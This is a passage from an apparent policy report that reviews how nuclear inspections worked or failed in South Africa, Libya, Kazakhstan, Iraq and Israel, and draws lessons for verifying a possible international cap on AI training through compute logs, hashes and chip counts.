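De Klerk became president in September 1989, decided in November to end the programme and gave the order on 26 February 1990 to destroy the bombs. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. By then the dismantling was essentially complete, but the last of the uranium did not leave Armscor, the state arms company, until the night of 5 September. The agreement that let in IAEA inspectors took effect ten days later. South Africa then declared its uranium but did not mention that much of it had come from bombs. The treaty did not require it to disclose this.

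For the next 16 months the government gave inspectors access to everything they asked to see but let them form a false picture of it. They asked to visit Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari Desert, and found a corrugated metal shed. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The shed stood over one of two shafts engineers had dug for a nuclear test. The inspectors reported no evidence of testing there, which was literally correct, since South Africa had abandoned the site before using it. Officials readily opened such places but claimed not to know in detail what they had been for, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos in *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*.

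South Africa had declared far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed, and the inspectors recognised that it might have come from an abandoned weapons programme. Demetrius Perricos, a leader of the inspection team, later said that the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself if South Africa had not confessed (PNNL, *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history). On 24 March 1993, President F.W. de Klerk told Parliament about the bombs. He complained that allegations of a hidden uranium stockpile were harming the country's nuclear exports, and offered inspectors full access to the old weapons facilities (De Klerk 1993, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). A week earlier he had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents, and his officials finished most of it the day before the speech.

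### Checking that nothing was missing

Inspectors could weigh and measure the uranium South Africa had declared. To show that it had kept none back, they had to work out how much it had ever made. Uranium-235 does not vanish in an enrichment plant, so the amounts must balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

A small error in measuring the waste can leave a lot of uranium-235 unaccounted for. Suppose a plant takes in 300 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 2,133 kg of uranium-235, and discharges 299 tonnes of waste. If the waste is 0.5 percent uranium-235, it holds 1,495 kg, which leaves 638 kg for the product. If the true figure is 0.48 percent, the waste holds only 1,435 kg, and the other 60 kg is somewhere else. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

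These figures are invented, but the difficulty was real. Stumpf describes more than 270 cylinders of waste that together held far more uranium-235 than the enriched product did. Nobody had measured their contents precisely, because the waste was worth almost nothing. The inspectors calculated the balance in 1992 and found an "apparent discrepancy".

The inspectors then asked how much the plant could have produced. From thousands of daily records, they used hand calculators to reconstruct 15 years of operation, based on the feed rates, the number of separation units running and, for the years since 1980, the electricity consumed. They were lucky to have the records, since the rules required South Africa to keep only five years' worth. To check for forgery, they sent samples to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and paper and all got the same result. By September 1993,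 after 22 missions, the IAEA thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's output matched the declaration. A discrepancy at a second, larger plant took longer to explain. Von Baeckmann and colleagues report that the larger plant's accountants had entered inaccurate nominal values for the waste instead of measured ones.

The inspectors also had to verify that the bombs had been destroyed. Armscor had kept a log book for each weapon and some of its numbered parts. Perricos spent four days in a vault matching the numbers to the records, with a Norwegian colleague who could follow the Afrikaans because he knew Dutch. South Africa restricted who could see the papers because they described its bomb designs. After the check, the papers were burned in the desert so that nobody could use them to rebuild the weapons, which also meant that nobody could repeat the check.

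Some gaps remained because South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experiments, or of how it took apart its first device. The IAEA could vouch for the highly enriched uranium within two years, but took much longer to conclude that there was no secret activity. In 2002 South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to list the country among those with no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

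An AI agreement could borrow only part of this method. A government could not use a balance of materials to show that it had deleted a forbidden model, because copying a model takes nothing from the original. But inspectors could reconstruct a data centre's past work from its operating records, as they did at Pelindaba, and hashes collected at the time would be harder to forge than paper records. Someone would have to collect those hashes before a dispute arose. At Pelindaba, the records existed because South Africa's engineers had kept daily sheets for their own reasons.

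### Two autocrats open up

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and later violated it. It secretly produced a little plutonium, according to Dawn's *Libya produced plutonium* (2004). The Arms Control Association reported that Libya also bought uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the gas, and by December 2003 had received a large number of parts, "mainly casings", according to an IAEA finding quoted by the Acronym Institute. It was therefore years from a bomb when it announced on 19 December, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

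The head of the IAEA was in Tripoli before the end of the month. In January inspectors listed and sealed the sensitive equipment, and American and British teams helped remove it from the country under IAEA supervision, according to the IAEA (2004). On 10 March the agency's board found that Libya had violated its obligations and reported the matter to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only". The same resolution, reproduced in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004), commended Libya for correcting the violations. Libya signed the Additional Protocol that day.

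Gaddafi opened Libya's nuclear programme to inspection but, in breach of a separate disarmament treaty, hid several hundred shells filled with mustard agent from the international chemical weapons inspectorate. The government that replaced his declared the shells in 2011 and 2012. The same ruler was open about one programme and cheated on the other, so his form of government cannot by itself explain both.

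When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Kazakhstan had nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the launch codes. The last warheads had gone to Russia by April 1995. The Ulba plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk also held uranium left over from a Soviet submarine project. Tirpak's *Project Sapphire* recounts that Washington learned of the uranium in autumn 1993 and was alarmed by how poorly the plant was guarded. A year later, 31 American specialists went there in secret to pack it up. A military report that DTRA, the Pentagon's threat-reduction agency, later declassified put the load at roughly 2,200 kg, in forms ranging from lumps of metal to fuel rods and contaminated graphite. The load contained 581 kg of uranium. It left for Tennessee on 21 November 1994, according to NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, which also gives the Kazakh account that Nazarbayev proposed the removal and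 that Russia knew of it.

The IAEA had little to do with removing the warheads and the Ulba uranium from Kazakhstan. Its full inspection agreement with the country came into force only in August 1995, after both were gone. Removing dangerous material is simpler than monitoring it indefinitely, and the removal spared Kazakhstan and the inspectors much of the work that South Africa's history required.

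Nazarbayev was meanwhile tightening his control. He dissolved parliament in March 1995 and extended his term by referendum the next month. He later gained an exemption from term limits and stayed in office until 2019. He cooperated on nuclear matters throughout. Kazakhstan worked with Russia and the United States until 2012 to seal off plutonium left in tunnels at the old Soviet test site, and in 2017 it opened a store of reactor fuel at Ulba that the IAEA owns and manages.

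### What changed first

None of the three countries democratized before deciding to accept inspection. Black South Africans first voted in a national election in April 1994, more than four years after de Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed and more than two after the inspectors arrived. Libya never democratized under Gaddafi, and Kazakhstan became more authoritarian. A new leader was not necessary either, since Gaddafi gave up a programme he had founded.

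Reform still mattered in South Africa because foreign governments cared how the country was ruled, which had little to do with the power of its voters or courts. South Africa was isolated mainly because of apartheid, its system of white rule. Stumpf says the government therefore saw no value in joining the NPT without reform at home, because other countries would have kept their sanctions in place. De Klerk later recalled that his foreign minister, Pik Botha, had urged him both to free Nelson Mandela and to dismantle the weapons. Political change increased what South Africa could gain from inspection. Foreign governments could set a similar condition for an autocracy that had no plans to hold elections but was willing to change some other policy.

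Officials in Pretoria also began arguing about the bomb before de Klerk took over. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (van Wyk and Möser, 2019) describes a September 1988 paper in which the foreign ministry argued that the bomb had deterred neither guerrilla attacks nor sanctions, and that confirming its existence might provoke the superpowers to strike first. Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation, which made the uranium, wanted to continue. But by late 1989 Armscor had become more interested in satellites and conventional weapons, and the corporation wanted to sell its services abroad. De Klerk remembered no serious opposition to giving up the bomb.

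De Klerk gave the reduced threat as his main reason for disarming. In December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa had agreed on the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops from Angola, and Soviet power collapsed within a year. De Klerk told Möser in 2017 that these events had left anyone who might have opposed him without arguments. A reduced threat explains South Africa's decision well, but it is a poor explanation for Libya, where Gaddafi, if anything, disarmed because the threat had grown. His talks with London and Washington began in March 2003, the month in which American and British troops invaded Iraq, and in October the Americans and their allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

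Gaddafi wanted relief from sanctions as well as safety from invasion. Libyan officials had offered to discuss their chemical weapons in 1999, well before the Iraq war, as part of an effort to end sanctions over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie. The UN lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya agreed to compensate the victims' families, but American sanctions remained. Libya probably changed its policy because of sanctions and the wish to sell more oil, and the invasion of Iraq and the captured ship probably sped up the change.

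Sanctions had mixed effects in South Africa. In 1976 the United States stopped delivering fuel for a research reactor that was already under IAEA inspection, and kept South Africa's advance payment. Stumpf argues that this helped push the country towards the bomb and lost the Americans what little leverage they had. He had worked for the nuclear industry that suffered the sanctions, but his reasoning does not depend on his loyalties, because a government that has already lost its fuel supply has less to lose by building weapons. Ten years later, much broader sanctions gave the government more to gain from ending its isolation, once it was ready to change the policy that had caused that isolation.

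The wish for recognition is the motive easiest to find in all three cases. South Africa resumed its seat at the IAEA's General Conference in September 1991 after a 12-year absence, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions. Koch (2004) reported in *Libya Signs Accord for Surprise Nuke Checks* that Libya's disarmament was part of a pledge to end its international isolation. Kazakhstan was a new state that needed investment and foreign friends, and in December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States gave it security assurances. Its choice was also easier than South Africa's because, as van Wyk and Möser point out, it lacked the means to maintain the weapons. This fits Solingen's argument about trade and investment, which applies whether or not leaders answer to voters.

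An AI agreement with China could not offer the same reward, since China is already a recognised nuclear power and a leading trading nation. Access to advanced chips might come closest. South Africa had melted down its bombs before the inspectors came, and the Kazakh uranium had been moved to Tennessee. Neither country had much left that an enemy could exploit, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms, the monitor gained little from its access. A cap on AI training would leave both parties to the agreement with working data centres and military models to protect, so their governments would have more reason to keep inspectors out than de Klerk or Nazarbayev had.

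### Who would inherit the bombs

South Africa may have had another motive that the other two countries did not. Its white government expected eventually to hand power to the African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's movement, which it had fought for decades. The government destroyed the weapons and most of the paperwork before a government elected by the majority could decide what to do with them.

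The evidence conflicts on whether South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons to keep them from the ANC. A foreign ministry note of November 1989 records that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the NPT as soon as possible in view of a possible ANC takeover. Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, later called the prospect of an ANC inheritance "an important reason for dismantling the nuclear arsenal". He worried in particular about Mandela's friendship with Gaddafi. Stumpf said that this prospect had not been the deciding factor for de Klerk, who did not want to complicate an already difficult transfer of power. Van Wyk and Möser found that de Klerk never mentioned the risk that the ANC would spread nuclear weapons.

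De Klerk's silence is weak evidence, because a president negotiating with the ANC could hardly have said that he did not trust it with the bomb. The order of events fits either motive, since a government would have destroyed the weapons quickly and secretly whether it feared its successors or wanted to join the NPT without a scandal. The destruction of the documents is also ambiguous, because the IAEA itself recommended destroying the remaining design information. The note of November 1989 is the best evidence, because its author was recording current views and had no reputation to protect. It shows that the fear existed in the nuclear establishment when the decision was made, but not that it motivated de Klerk.

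If the fear did matter, democratization contributed to disarmament in an unusual way, because the prospect of elections led the outgoing rulers to take the choice away from voters. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, they delayed disclosure partly because of the country's political strife and partly because they feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Democratic accountability played almost no part in the decision to disarm, since only a few ministers had known that the bombs existed. It mattered more afterwards. Mandela's government adopted a policy against weapons of mass destruction within months of taking office, and later governments have kept to that policy.

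### The Libya precedent

Gaddafi's bargain gave him about seven years of trade and diplomatic acceptance. In February 2011 a revolt began in Benghazi, and the next month the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. The United States, Britain and France, and then NATO, led an air campaign that helped the rebels win. The rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

Other governments drew a lesson from this before the war ended. On 21 March 2011 Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said that Gaddafi had loaded his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handed it to the West, and he contrasted Libya's position with Iran's. The next day North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's nuclear disarmament a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. North Korean state media cited Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein again in January 2016, after the country's fourth nuclear test. In 2018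 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea's disarmament. North Korea objected angrily, and Trump cited its hostility when he cancelled a summit between the two countries. He soon reinstated the summit, and it took place on the original date.

These are public statements by governments that wanted to justify their nuclear programmes. North Korea had already tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's fall cannot explain why it built them. Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspection in 2015, four years after Khamenei's speech. The precedent may have made agreements harder to reach, but it did not prevent this one.

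The usual reply is that disarmament did not cause Gaddafi's fall. Libyans rebelled against four decades of repression, encouraged by the revolts in Tunisia and Egypt, and a nuclear bomb would have been little use against crowds in his own cities. He also had no bomb to give up, and he had so few working parts in 2003 that he probably would not have had one by 2011 even if he had kept trying. In 2018 Choe Son Hui, a North Korean vice-minister, similarly dismissed Libya as a country that had merely installed some equipment and fiddled with it.

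The reply explains the revolt better than its outcome. Gaddafi's forces were at the edge of Benghazi when the bombing began, and he might well have survived if foreign aircraft had not intervened. NATO probably would not have attacked a Libya with even a few nuclear weapons, although the roughly ten tonnes of mustard agent he still had did not deter it. Even without foreseeing a revolt eight years later, a ruler deciding in 2003 whether to disarm could have known that he would be giving up a chance of protection.

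The United States and Britain had never promised to defend Gaddafi against his own people, so they broke no explicit commitment, but that may not reassure a ruler who fears for his survival. The American president who ordered the strikes was not the one who had made the bargain. Open debate and constitutional limits are supposed to make democratic promises credible, but they did not protect Gaddafi, who had relied on better relations.

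The precedent matters most to rulers who cannot leave office safely, most of whom are autocrats. A defeated prime minister usually can, but for Gaddafi losing power meant death, so even a small increase in that risk could outweigh years of additional trade. The effect depends more on how secure a regime is than on whether it is autocratic. It would be weaker for China's leaders under a cap on AI training, because they would keep their nuclear weapons, which already make a Libyan-style foreign intervention extremely unlikely.

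## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: a regime that disarmed and could not prove it

Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes nine months after American and British troops invaded Iraq in search of stockpiles that no longer existed. Saddam Hussein had ordered the destruction of most of Iraq's banned weapons in the summer of 1991. His men did the work in secret and kept few records, and over the next twelve years his government could not prove that the weapons were gone.

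### Twelve years of inspections

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA would check the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the rest. The sanctions that had cut off most of Iraq's trade since it invaded Kuwait would stay until the council agreed that Iraq had complied. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) calls this coercive disarmament rather than arms control. Iraq accepted the terms under threat of renewed war and gained no right to inspect anyone else.

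Iraqi weapons scientists advised declaring everything at once, according to Braut-Hegghammer's lecture *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), which draws on the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who oversaw the programmes, decided that Iraq would declare only what outsiders already knew. Within weeks, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment usable only for making nuclear weapons. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme, then admitted it days later. It still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. The leadership "appears to have panicked", according to a CIA review quoted in Time. Iraq burned, blew up or buried the weapons and got rid of much of the evidence that they had existed.

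By 1992 the inspectors were telling Washington and London in private that Iraq no longer threatened its region and that only the accounting remained. But the secret destruction had made an exact account impossible. Inspectors could dig up a pit of burnt shells and show that Iraq had destroyed some, but not how many it had made. In January 2003 Hans Blix, by then the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s, while an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of poison, but they could also have existed only on paper, and nobody found them after the invasion.

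In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Kamel, who had quarrelled with Saddam's family, fled to Jordan and told inspectors about biological warheads and a 1990 crash programme to build a nuclear bomb. He also told them, correctly, that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Within a week Saddam's officials had listed what Kamel knew, and they then declared all of it. They boxed up hidden documents, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA later judged that Iraq's major efforts at concealment ended that year. UNSCOM responded at the time by investigating how Iraq had hidden so much, which meant asking to enter Saddam's palaces and the offices of his security services.

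Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in August 1998. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and for almost four years the UN carried out none of the weapons inspections that Resolution 687 required. Inspections resumed in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, led by a successor body that the Security Council had created in 1999 (Ritter 2000, *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*). The main violation that Blix's teams dealt with was a set of missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres. The invasion began in March 2003.

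An American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, then spent more than a year looking for the weapons. Its report, usually called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its arsenal in 1991, contrary to what American officials had believed. It also found that Saddam hoped to rebuild part of the arsenal once sanctions ended, chiefly to counter Iran, so the officials had been partly right about his intentions.

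One popular explanation, that Saddam lied about the weapons to keep Iran guessing, is hard to reconcile with years of public Iraqi statements that the weapons were gone. Saddam himself gave this explanation to the FBI after his capture, according to the National Security Archive (2013). *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of American pressure on Iraq that uses captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, found no new evidence for it. Three other explanations have more support in the Iraqi records.

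### Inspectors and Saddam's guards

Iraq's Special Security Organization both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. An inspector who learned how it moved and stored secret documents would also learn something about how it moved and protected him. The palaces posed the same problem, since they were large enough to hide a laboratory and Saddam slept in them. Coe and Vaynman, who build on earlier research in the captured records, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

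Saddam had good reason to worry, because throughout these years the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In June 1996, inspectors were demanding entry to security sites, and Saddam's agents broke up a coup plot the CIA had backed. Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) reports that in January 1999 Washington admitted eavesdropping inside Iraq, but said it had done so only to help the UN find weapons. In the captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it still had weapons to hide.

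The formal model only partly covers a ruler who refuses inspectors without intending to cheat. That case fits the confrontations of 1996 to 1998 well, but it fits 1991 less well, because Iraq was then obstructing inspectors to hide real weapons programmes. In late 2002, when Saddam was in more danger of losing power than ever, his government ordered guards to let inspectors in even without Iraqi escorts. By then, refusing had become the more immediate threat to his survival. Fear of overthrow can therefore lead a ruler to admit inspectors or keep them out, depending on which choice he thinks will bring him down sooner.

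### The cost of admitting a lie

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Braut-Hegghammer uses the title phrase to describe Iraq's position. Both new admissions and continued denial made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions.

In the spring of 1995, when UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme, Saddam's advisers debated whether to admit it. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to, because Russia and France could then argue for easing sanctions. Kamel objected that Iraq had concealed its biological weapons inside its declarations about chemical ones, so admitting to them would lead the inspectors to reopen every file they had closed. The advisers agreed to say that Iraq had made large quantities of biological agent but had never put any into a weapon, which hardly anyone could believe. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading figure in the nuclear programme, later wrote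 that "one cover-up led to another, and another" (quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, a blog post about a history of the inspections).

Some officials feared for themselves because Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and in private they talked about the Nuremberg trials. Early in 2002 the government considered answering American accusations by printing its old weapons declarations in newspapers. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, reveal details of Iraq's missiles and breach treaties against spreading weapons knowledge. In the papers that Braut-Hegghammer read, nobody objected that publication would reveal an active programme.

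The other half of the argument is that Saddam did not fully control his own officials. When he finally ordered full cooperation, many of his subordinates did not comply. The official in charge of dealing with inspectors spent hours pleading with his own staff to obey. Some people had hidden centrifuge designs and other documents in their gardens, either to sell them or to keep them until the next government. Senior ministers did not believe Saddam when he told them that Iraq had no banned weapons, and Saddam himself kept asking whether anyone was still running a programme. Baghdad also told guards and officials never to mention nerve gas, because a stray remark might look like a violation, but foreign observers mistook such precautions for a clean-up operation.

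Much of this evidence comes from the private archives of men who had served Saddam and later had good reason to present themselves as honest and powerless. Their memos from the time are more convincing than their recollections, because nobody in Baghdad in 2002 could have been writing for post-war historians. The motive for the early cover-ups also seems to have changed. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, at first assumed that Saddam meant to revive it. He had the enrichment laboratory at Rashdiya stripped, its topsoil removed and a uranium-free replica built. By 1993 he had concluded that the deceptions were mainly a reaction to foreign pressure.

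### A reward that Washington could not promise

*Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that this account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Its own explanation is that Saddam stopped cooperating because he came to believe that the United States would punish Iraq whatever it did. Suppose sanctions relief is worth *B* to a government and full compliance costs it *C*. If relief has a probability *p* with compliance and *q* without it, complying makes sense only when

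(*p* − *q*)*B* > *C*

If *B* is 10, *C* is 2, and compliance raises the chance of relief from 10 to 50 percent, the left side is 4 and the government should comply. If the chance stays at 10 percent either way, the left side is zero. Harsher sanctions do not help in that case, because they raise *B* but the difference between *p* and *q* is still zero.

The record of Iraqi concessions gave Saddam little reason to think that compliance improved his chances.

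| Date | What Iraq conceded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1991 | Admitted its nuclear weapons programme | More demands, and sanctions stayed |
| November 1993 | Accepted long-term monitoring of key sites | Sanctions stayed |
| August 1995 | Handed over hidden documents | UNSCOM investigated how Iraq had hidden them |
| November 2002 | Readmitted inspectors | The United States and Britain invaded four months later |

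In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained that he had surrendered all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He was exaggerating, since Iraq was still hiding a great deal, but by the late 1990s American officials were confirming his view that Iraq would get nothing for disarming. Resolution 687 left the lifting of sanctions to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected ending sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

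Open debate is supposed to make a democracy's commitments credible, but in the United States it made plain that a promise of sanctions relief would not be kept. A State Department official recalled that a hostile Congress "would have leapt down our throats" if the administration had greatly loosened the sanctions. In Baghdad, Saddam's vice-presidents had likewise discussed how the coming American election would rule out relief.

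The explanation has gaps. When the Security Council offered in April 1995 to let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, Saddam refused and held out for an end to all sanctions. *Sanctions with Inspectors* also concedes that its theory cannot explain why he readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had less hope of a reward than ever. The Foreign Service Journal suggests that he did so because Russia and France had assured him that they would block UN approval for an attack, and he may have expected the council finally to promise an end to sanctions if inspectors found nothing by a set date. He also assumed that Washington must already know he had no weapons.

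By 2003, better proof might not have saved Saddam. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023) reports that scholars still disagree about the reasons for the war. Some stress fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and others stress a wish to preserve American dominance and spread democracy. If the second group is right, no records would have prevented the invasion. In March 2003 George W. Bush demanded that Saddam leave the country within 48 hours, but he had said privately that "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway".

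The three explanations fit different years. Fear of admitting past lies best explains the regime's behavior up to 1995, and fear for its own safety best explains the later fights over palaces and security offices. The lack of a reward best explains why Saddam gave up on inspections altogether in 1998.

### What personal rule added

Much of Iraq's behaviour did not depend on its being a dictatorship. Any government would hesitate to give a list of its arms factories to a country that was bombing it and could use the list to choose targets, and would tire of making concessions for a reward that never came. South Africa, which was not a personal dictatorship, also declared its uranium without mentioning its bombs and destroyed the programme's papers. It got away with this because its engineers had kept daily production records and because no foreign power was using the inspections to bring down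 de Klerk.

Other parts of the story depended on Saddam's power over everyone around him. Kamel could overrule the scientists in 1991 because people assumed he spoke for Saddam. Officials feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even when he had authorised it. They had also learned to tell him what he wanted to hear. In 1985 the vice-chairman of the atomic energy commission promised him that the nuclear programme would reach its goals by 1990, apparently without consulting the commission's other leaders. Saddam also entrusted his personal protection and his weapons to the same small service.

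The Soviet Union was also an autocracy, but in 1986 Marshal Akhromeyev could argue openly against inspection, lose, and then announce the new policy himself. Saddam's subordinates quietly disobeyed his orders to cooperate. This suggests that the kind of autocracy affects whether a government can carry out an agreement it has decided to keep.

Gaddafi's rule in Libya was as personal as Saddam's, yet he opened his nuclear programme within weeks. Unlike Saddam, he had negotiated a bargain with Washington and London, which wanted it to succeed and rewarded him for it. His programme was also much smaller, and he had just seen what happened to Iraq. Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered, but Libya shows that personal rule alone does not make a country impossible to inspect.

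### Records that a government does not control

Between 2004 and 2011, American troops in Iraq came across almost 5,000 chemical shells and other munitions from the 1980s. These were scattered leftovers, too old to be the arsenal Washington had described. Saddam's government had probably lost track of most of them, so its declarations would have been false even if every official had tried to tell the truth.

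A government that accepted a cap on AI training could end up in the same position as Iraq. Its declaration would rest on logs from hundreds of companies, universities and ministries. An engineer might have deleted old logs to save storage, a local official might have reported idle chips as busy to keep a subsidy, or a laboratory might have wiped the evidence of an unauthorised experiment. The ministry that collected the figures might not know that any were false or incomplete.

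Even a small gap in a country's compute logs could hide a violation. In the earlier example of a country with a million chips, a forbidden run would fit into 8 percent of the year's computing, so if the logs for that share are missing, the remaining logs cannot rule out a violation. For a country with ten million chips, a gap of 0.8 percent is enough. A government that later found the missing logs would face Kamel's 1995 objection, because handing them over would show that its first declaration was wrong and invite questions about all the others.

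Hashes would prevent many of these disputes, but they could not replace records missing from the years before the agreement, or show that an entry was true when it was hashed. The first declaration would therefore be the riskiest, as it was for Iraq. The parties could reduce the risk by allowing a fixed period in which either could correct its declaration without penalty, and by forbidding anyone to destroy old records or hardware without the other side present. A personal dictatorship would probably benefit least from such a period, because its officials would have to report their mistakes to the ruler before the declaration could be corrected.

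The reward would be less of a problem if the United States and China were under the same cap, since each would gain the other's restraint and could verify it. The problem would return if Washington offered something extra for Chinese compliance, such as access to advanced chips. Congress would have to allow the sales, and a president who could not win its approval would be offering Beijing much the same bargain that Saddam gave up on in 1998.

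## Israel and India: nuclear deception by democracies

Israel was building a nuclear bomb in the 1960s but convinced visiting American scientists that it was not, whereas Saddam Hussein later failed to convince inspectors of the fact that he had no banned weapons. India promised to use a Canadian reactor only for peaceful purposes, then in 1974 exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. Both countries scored at least 9 on the Polity scale, where 6 commonly counts as democratic, although Israel kept most of its Arab citizens under military administration until 1966. These cases suggest that elections, parliaments and a free press do not reliably stop governments from deceiving other countries.

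### The plant under the Negev

Israel began building its nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, with French help. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, but the plutonium stays in the highly radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. A reactor without such a plant could plausibly be for research. France agreed to supply both, and the reprocessing plant was built six storeys underground. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that very few people in either country knew about the reprocessing plant.

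American diplomats first heard of the Dimona project in mid-1960 from an American company official (National Security Archive, 2015). When the American ambassador asked about the site while flying past it, an Israeli official improvised and said it was a textile plant. In December, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science.

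### Kennedy's demand

Two American scientists toured Dimona in May 1961 and reported that their hosts had concealed nothing. According to *American Scientists’ Visit to Israel’s Dimona Reactor* (Battle, 1961), Israel had insisted on keeping the visit secret, and the State Department preferred a secret visit to none. A second visit, in September 1962, lasted 45 minutes.

In April 1963 John F. Kennedy asked for two visits a year to Israel's reactor. The State Department had a technical reason for that number (National Security Archive, 2019). A research reactor would need new fuel about every two years, but an operator who wanted the most weapons-grade plutonium would change the fuel about every six months, because plutonium left longer in the reactor becomes less suitable for bombs. With only one visit a year, the operator could irradiate a load of fuel and replace it before the visitors returned.

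Ben-Gurion answered Kennedy with long letters about the danger of another Holocaust and asked for an American security guarantee. Kennedy kept returning to Dimona and warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about the reactor. Ben-Gurion resigned in June before the ambassador could deliver the most detailed of Kennedy's letters, and his successor, Levi Eshkol, received nearly the same text within days of taking office. Eshkol asked the ambassador whether the United States also expected to inspect India's nuclear work. After almost seven weeks, he agreed to regular visits but did not commit to two a year.

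In September 1963, Eshkol told senior ministers that he feared the American visitors would discover the reprocessing plant, according to Cohen and Burr's *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (2021).

### Saturdays at Dimona

American teams visited once a year from 1964 to 1969. Before the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for two days on site, access to the operating records, independent measurements and the location of any plutonium. Eshkol refused, saying these terms would turn invited guests into inspectors and infringe Israel's sovereignty. Washington did not insist. The visits in 1961 and from 1964 to 1967 were all on Saturdays, the Jewish day of rest, when few employees were likely to be at work. In 1965 the hosts ended the tour in the late afternoon, before the team had entered every building.

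| Visit | Time at Dimona | What the visitors concluded | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | About 11 hours | They had seen every important facility | Building the underground plant |
| January 1965 | 10 hours | No weapons programme was likely soon | Finishing the plant |
| April 1966 | Just under 11 hours | Nothing pointed to weapons work | Starting to produce weapons-grade plutonium |
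| April 1967 | One day | No reprocessing plant existed | About a month from assembling its first devices |

Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They had to hide the underground plant and make the reactor look like a research machine that ran only occasionally. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991, citing anonymous Israelis, that the visitors saw a fake control room with false readings. The American documents neither confirm nor contradict this.

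The 1966 team came closest to a proper audit. It compared the site's records with what it could count or see, and accounted for 40.98 tonnes of uranium against a recorded supply of 40.96 tonnes, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966). The team wrote that "all questions were answered frankly and without hesitation". But Israel had also bought 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Argentina, and Dimona's new director claimed to know nothing about it. The reactor held 7.8 tonnes at a time, so the missing material could have filled it at least ten times, enough for at least five years if the fuel was changed every six months. The team realised that the Israelis could run this uranium through the reactor between visits, and its count of the declared stock could not rule that out. A count of a country's declared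 AI chips could likewise miss undeclared ones.

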